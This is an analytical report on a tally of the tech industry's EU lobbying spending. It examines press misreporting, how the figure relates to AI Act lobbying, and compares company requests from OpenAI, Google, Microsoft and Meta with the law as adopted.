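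The groups argue that the €113 million is conservative because they count the bottom of each bracket, and this holds even after allowing for double counting. If companies' true costs lie on average in the middle of their brackets, the eight largest spenders would add about €2.1 million to the total. The others would add at least €4.2 million, because their brackets are all at least 10 per cent wide, apart from the lowest, which the groups already count at its middle. Together these would raise the total by more than €6 million, while removing double-counted fees would lower it by about €4 million at most.

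The total is also too low because it omits unregistered companies and national lobbying, and because Amazon declared too little, if the complaint was right. "Conservative" is therefore a fair description of the €113 million as an estimate of all the industry's EU lobbying. In 2026 the groups also called their register-based total for the EU's largest corporate lobbyists "an underestimate", according to Pisonero Hernández in *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million*.

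The description does not fit the €113 million as a measure of spending on digital laws. It does not fit the growth rate either, because fuller declarations raise the total even if companies spend no more.

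## How was the tally read, and what does it show about the AI Act?

The two groups presented the tally as a warning about the power of the largest technology companies. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said that Big Tech's presence had grown "exponentially" and that its lobbying threatened to "fatally water down" laws such as the AI Act. Verena Leyendecker of LobbyControl found it worrying that lobbying budgets were growing while the market became more concentrated.

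The figures support only part of this. Two totals are too few to show exponential growth, and most of the 16.5 per cent rise was inflation. The tally also contains no data on market shares, so Leyendecker's point about concentration needs other evidence.

Vranken and Leyendecker both asked for stricter lobbying rules. Vranken wanted the EU to end privileged access for corporate lobbyists. Leyendecker also wanted ambitious enforcement of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, but did not mention the AI Act. LobbyControl's article mentions AI legislation only once, after those two laws. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021) reports an earlier warning by Max Bank of LobbyControl that the industry's lobbying could water down those two laws. Vranken applied the same warning to the AI Act, but gave no new data on AI lobbying.

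### How the press reported it

Agence Europe's *Companies in digital sector have substantially increased budget allocated to lobbying activities* and Table.Media's *Big tech lobby budget of 40 million* (2023) correctly attributed the €113 million total to the digital industry as a whole. Table.Media's headline applied "Big tech" only to the top ten's €40 million, although the top ten includes telecoms operators.

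Others blurred the difference between Big Tech and the wider tech industry. Dataconomy's *EU makes tech companies pay €113 million per year* (2023) called the spenders "tech behemoths", under a headline that makes it sound as if the EU charges companies the money. The groups had made the same mistake in a subheading in the English version of LobbyControl's article, which reads "Big Tech spends 113 million euros per year on lobbying in Brussels". The five Big Tech companies declared €28.25 million, a quarter of the total.

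Press coverage also narrowed the subject of the lobbying. Euronews' *Tech companies spend more than €100 million a year on EU lobbying* connected the increase with efforts to influence digital policy. The Next Web's *Tech companies spend €113M per year on lobbying EU policies* (2023) narrowed it further, presenting the AI Act as the industry's next battle. It joked that Big Tech still had time to spend "a million or two" before the law took effect, but did not mention that the total covers lobbying on any subject.

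Tech.eu's article, Techzine's *Big Tech boosts lobbies to European Union significantly* and AppleInsider's later report on the 2025 edition also contain smaller mistakes.

| Outlet | What it reported | What the groups had written |
|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | American companies account for about 20 per cent of "lobbying efforts" | Just under 20 per cent of the companies are American |
| Tech.eu | Legislation now governs the use of AI | The EU is still drawing up this legislation |
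| Tech.eu | The EU is tightening its rules on one-sided lobbying | The EU should tighten them |
| Techzine | Companies spend less than €200,000 on average | Three quarters of companies spend less than €200,000 |
| Techzine | Meta spends $8 million | Meta spends €8 million |
| AppleInsider | The total for 2023 was €131 million | The total was €113 million |

The Next Web's mistake is the most misleading, because American companies account for a much larger share of the money than of the companies. AppleInsider's figure is clearly a misprint, since the 33.6 per cent increase in the same article fits only €113 million.

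No company or trade association seems to have replied publicly to the 2023 tally, and the articles in The Next Web, Tech.eu and Techzine don't quote any. The closest thing to a reply came after the 2025 edition, when DigitalEurope attributed its growth to the digitalisation of other industries.

Several organisations have answered related criticism of their funding in SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft support, denied that this money shapes its conclusions. Allied for Startups and ACT, two associations with Big Tech funding, denied that sponsors decide their positions. Oxera, an economics consultancy that Amazon hired during the debate on the Digital Markets Act, said its work was analysis, not lobbying. These replies are about the organisations' independence and do not address the amounts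 in the register.

### How much of the money went on the AI Act?

The register does not show the AI Act's share, but the dates suggest it was fairly small. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) and *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023) cover the last weeks of the negotiations, which centred on foundation models. Developers can adapt these AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for many uses.

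| Date | Stage of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law |
| Late 2022 | The Council settles its position |
| June 2023 | The Parliament settles its position, and the trilogues (closed talks between the three institutions) begin |
| 10 November 2023 | The talks stall because France, Germany and Italy oppose strict rules for foundation models |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators announce a political agreement |
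| August 2024 | The law enters into force |

Most of the tally's data are for 2022, so they cover little or none of the lobbying during the trilogues. Some of the 2022 spending went to lobbying on the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory had counted at least 565 meetings on the Act between members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and business interests by February 2023, according to PYMNTS.

But lobbyists were also working on the Digital Services Act, which the Parliament and the Council agreed on in April 2022. *Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024), a study of how companies tried to influence that law, says it led most large platforms to increase their lobbying staff and spending. The main example is Meta's €8 million and 17 lobbyists in 2022, the same figures that put Meta at the top of the 2023 tally. The study cannot separate Meta's costs by law either, but the Digital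 Services Act fits the timing better than the AI Act does.

*Byte by byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory's report on AI Act lobbying, was published two months after the tally and states that the proposal to regulate general-purpose AI "coincided with" the rise in lobbying spending from €97 million to €113 million. In March 2023, the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed classifying systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Most of the spending in the tally came before then, so it cannot have been a reaction to that proposal. The report also attributes the rise mostly to Big Tech, but Big Tech accounted for about a third of it.

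### What companies asked for in the AI Act

Meeting records and leaked or released documents are much better evidence on the AI Act than the €113 million figure. For *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory used records that the Parltrack project had collected from the Parliament's website by 12 October 2023. The group counted a meeting as being about AI if its title or a related field mentioned AI.

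MEPs had registered 277 such meetings in 2023, of which 185, or 67 per cent, were with companies and trade associations. About one in ten was with civil society. Senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their private offices.

The records probably miss some meetings, since not all MEPs had to publish theirs before November 2023. They also cover every kind of business, not only the digital industry. Still, industry had far more recorded meetings on AI than its critics did. Lobbying of the Parliament peaked at 67 meetings in March 2023, when MEPs were debating general-purpose AI.

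Documents show what some of the companies wanted. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained Commission files on OpenAI through freedom of information requests, including a seven-page paper that the company sent to officials in September 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers from Google, Microsoft and Meta through similar requests, some of them to the Swedish government. The table compares the companies' main requests with the law as adopted in 2024.

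| Request | Company | Does the adopted law match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Yes. Such models have separate rules, though systems built on them can be high-risk |
| Do not treat AI as high-risk because its output could pass for human work | OpenAI | Yes. The law relies on labelling instead |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education | OpenAI | Largely. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, unless they profile people |
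| Drop references to independent experts | Microsoft | Yes. Developers must test the most powerful models but may do so themselves |
| Report energy efficiency instead of environmental impact | Microsoft | Largely. Developers must document energy use, but not wider environmental effects |
| Regulate only the most capable foundation models | Google, Microsoft | No. All general-purpose models have some obligations |
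| Reject a stricter tier for advanced models | Google | No. Models with "systemic risk" have extra obligations |
| Limit transparency rules to deepfakes, or to images, audio and video | Google, Microsoft | No. Chatbots must normally identify themselves as AI, and developers must mark generated text |
| Do not require disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Mostly no. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, though not a full list of works |

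The companies got about half of what they wanted on these points, but Google's position shifted during the talks. In September 2023 it wanted rules only for the most capable models in high-risk uses. In October, after negotiators had begun to discuss a special tier for such models, Google asked them to reject the tier.

The law may match a company's request for reasons other than lobbying. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". She was referring to the Parliament's position of June 2023, which the article calls the "final text" although the trilogues were still to come. OpenAI replied that it had given its views at policymakers' request and that the draft had since changed substantially. Some politicians had their own objections, including Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, who thought the March 2023 proposal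 would put many harmless activities in the high-risk category.

It is also unclear why France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes their position to Big Tech's intense lobbying, and mentions visits to Europe by the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. But *Byte by byte* also describes France's hopes of building up its own AI company, Mistral AI, and Germany's similar interest in Aleph Alpha. About 150 European companies signed an open letter against the Parliament's rules, and one of the letter's organisers was the chairman of Airbus, which is not a digital company. Mistral was founded only in May 2023, so its lobbying contributes little or nothing to the €113 million.

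SOMO overstates the outcome when it says that the three countries' preferred version, self-regulation through codes of conduct, prevailed in December 2023. The adopted law has binding obligations for general-purpose AI. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, but the code does not replace the obligations.

### Does more money mean more influence?

Even an exact figure for AI Act lobbying would not show how much the lobbying achieved. Gorwa and colleagues point out that watchdog groups tend to write more about campaigns that seem to have succeeded than about those that failed. They think it may be impossible to isolate the effect of lobbying on a law like the Digital Services Act, because so many companies, governments and officials try to shape the text.

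Other circumstances matter besides money. Companies with many employees in Europe can have an advantage over foreign ones, and private deals become harder once an issue attracts public attention, as AI did after the launch of ChatGPT. Digital companies also lobby against each other. During the negotiations on the Digital Services Act, Spotify and other companies campaigned for stricter rules on app stores, focusing on Apple. A total for the whole industry therefore combines spending by companies with opposing aims.

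The EU adopted both the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act despite the industry's large budgets, and The Next Web concluded that Big Tech had lost those battles. SOMO sees a more mixed result. The final Digital Services Act did not fully ban advertising based on tracking users, and the Digital Markets Act's rules on opening app stores contained exceptions that Apple had lobbied for.

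The campaigners say that money buys access, which gives companies more opportunities to influence a law. During the AI Act trilogues, Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set its own wording for dozens of articles beside the positions of the three institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that only an organisation with many full-time lobbyists could produce something so detailed. A large budget could plausibly help in this way, since negotiators short of time may welcome a ready-made text.

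The companies that declare the most spending do not always have the most meetings, though. By June 2024 Google had 367 recorded meetings with the Commission, compared with 225 for Meta and 105 for Apple, according to Gorwa and colleagues. Yet Meta and Apple both declared more spending than Google in the 2023 tally.

Access does not guarantee success either. The environmental group WWF had 431 meetings with the Parliament and the Commission between June 2024 and autumn 2026, while Google had 302, according to a *Financial Times* analysis summarised in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026). Environmental groups still struggled to prevent several changes to EU climate policy. A large lobbying budget therefore probably helps a company get heard, but it is a poor measure of how much that company changes a law.

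### How the figure is used now

Researchers use the groups' work mainly as a source of data. Gorwa and colleagues cite the 2021 study and a 2023 text by Corporate Europe Observatory for the claim that technology has become the biggest lobbying sector. They take company figures from LobbyFacts, but advise being cautious and seeking further evidence when watchdog groups claim that a company influenced a particular decision.

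Since 2025 the €113 million has mostly served as a baseline for the newer total of €151 million. The groups now cite the increase in a dispute over the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen EU rules on data protection and AI. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) compared the proposals with the positions of large technology companies and their associations, and found many similarities. They argued that the Commission appeared to be giving in to lobbying backed by a "record-breaking" budget.

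The link between spending and AI policy is stronger for the first half of 2025 than for 2023, because AI was the most lobbied topic in that period, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), which summarises the groups' findings. But the total still includes lobbying on other topics. SOMO repeats the earlier mistake of attributing all lobbying spending to one policy area when it describes the more than €35 million that the five Big Tech companies spent in 2025 as money for influencing technology regulation.

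The omnibus negotiations also show that an annual spending total explains little about a particular decision. In early 2026, governments in the Council were trying to reverse some of the Commission's proposals, and a worried Meta lobbyist emailed a Danish official about this. By October the Council had approved far-reaching cuts to data protection, according to Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*. Duffy blames lobbying by Big Tech and support from the German and Irish governments. The emails and draft texts are useful evidence for this account of why the Council changed course within seven months.

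Some European businesses want looser rules, as American companies do. Malte Lohan, who heads the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, told the *Financial Times* that simpler rules were a European concern as well as an American one. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' association, has made a similar argument.

The *Financial Times* measured lobbying differently, by combining the register with meeting records from the Parliament and the Commission since the 2024 European election. Google had 302 meetings, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, more than any single European company. Andersen puts Google's yearly spending at €5.5 million to €6 million and Kitson puts it at €4.5 million, so it is unclear whether the company's declared spending has fallen since 2023.

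Unlike spending declarations, meeting records can sometimes show which law a company was lobbying on. Google had 22 meetings about the digital omnibus, 7 per cent of its total. The *Financial Times* treats its counts as estimates, because it found errors and gaps in the records and had to check them by hand. MEPs also held about 29,000 meetings with organisations that were not in the register.
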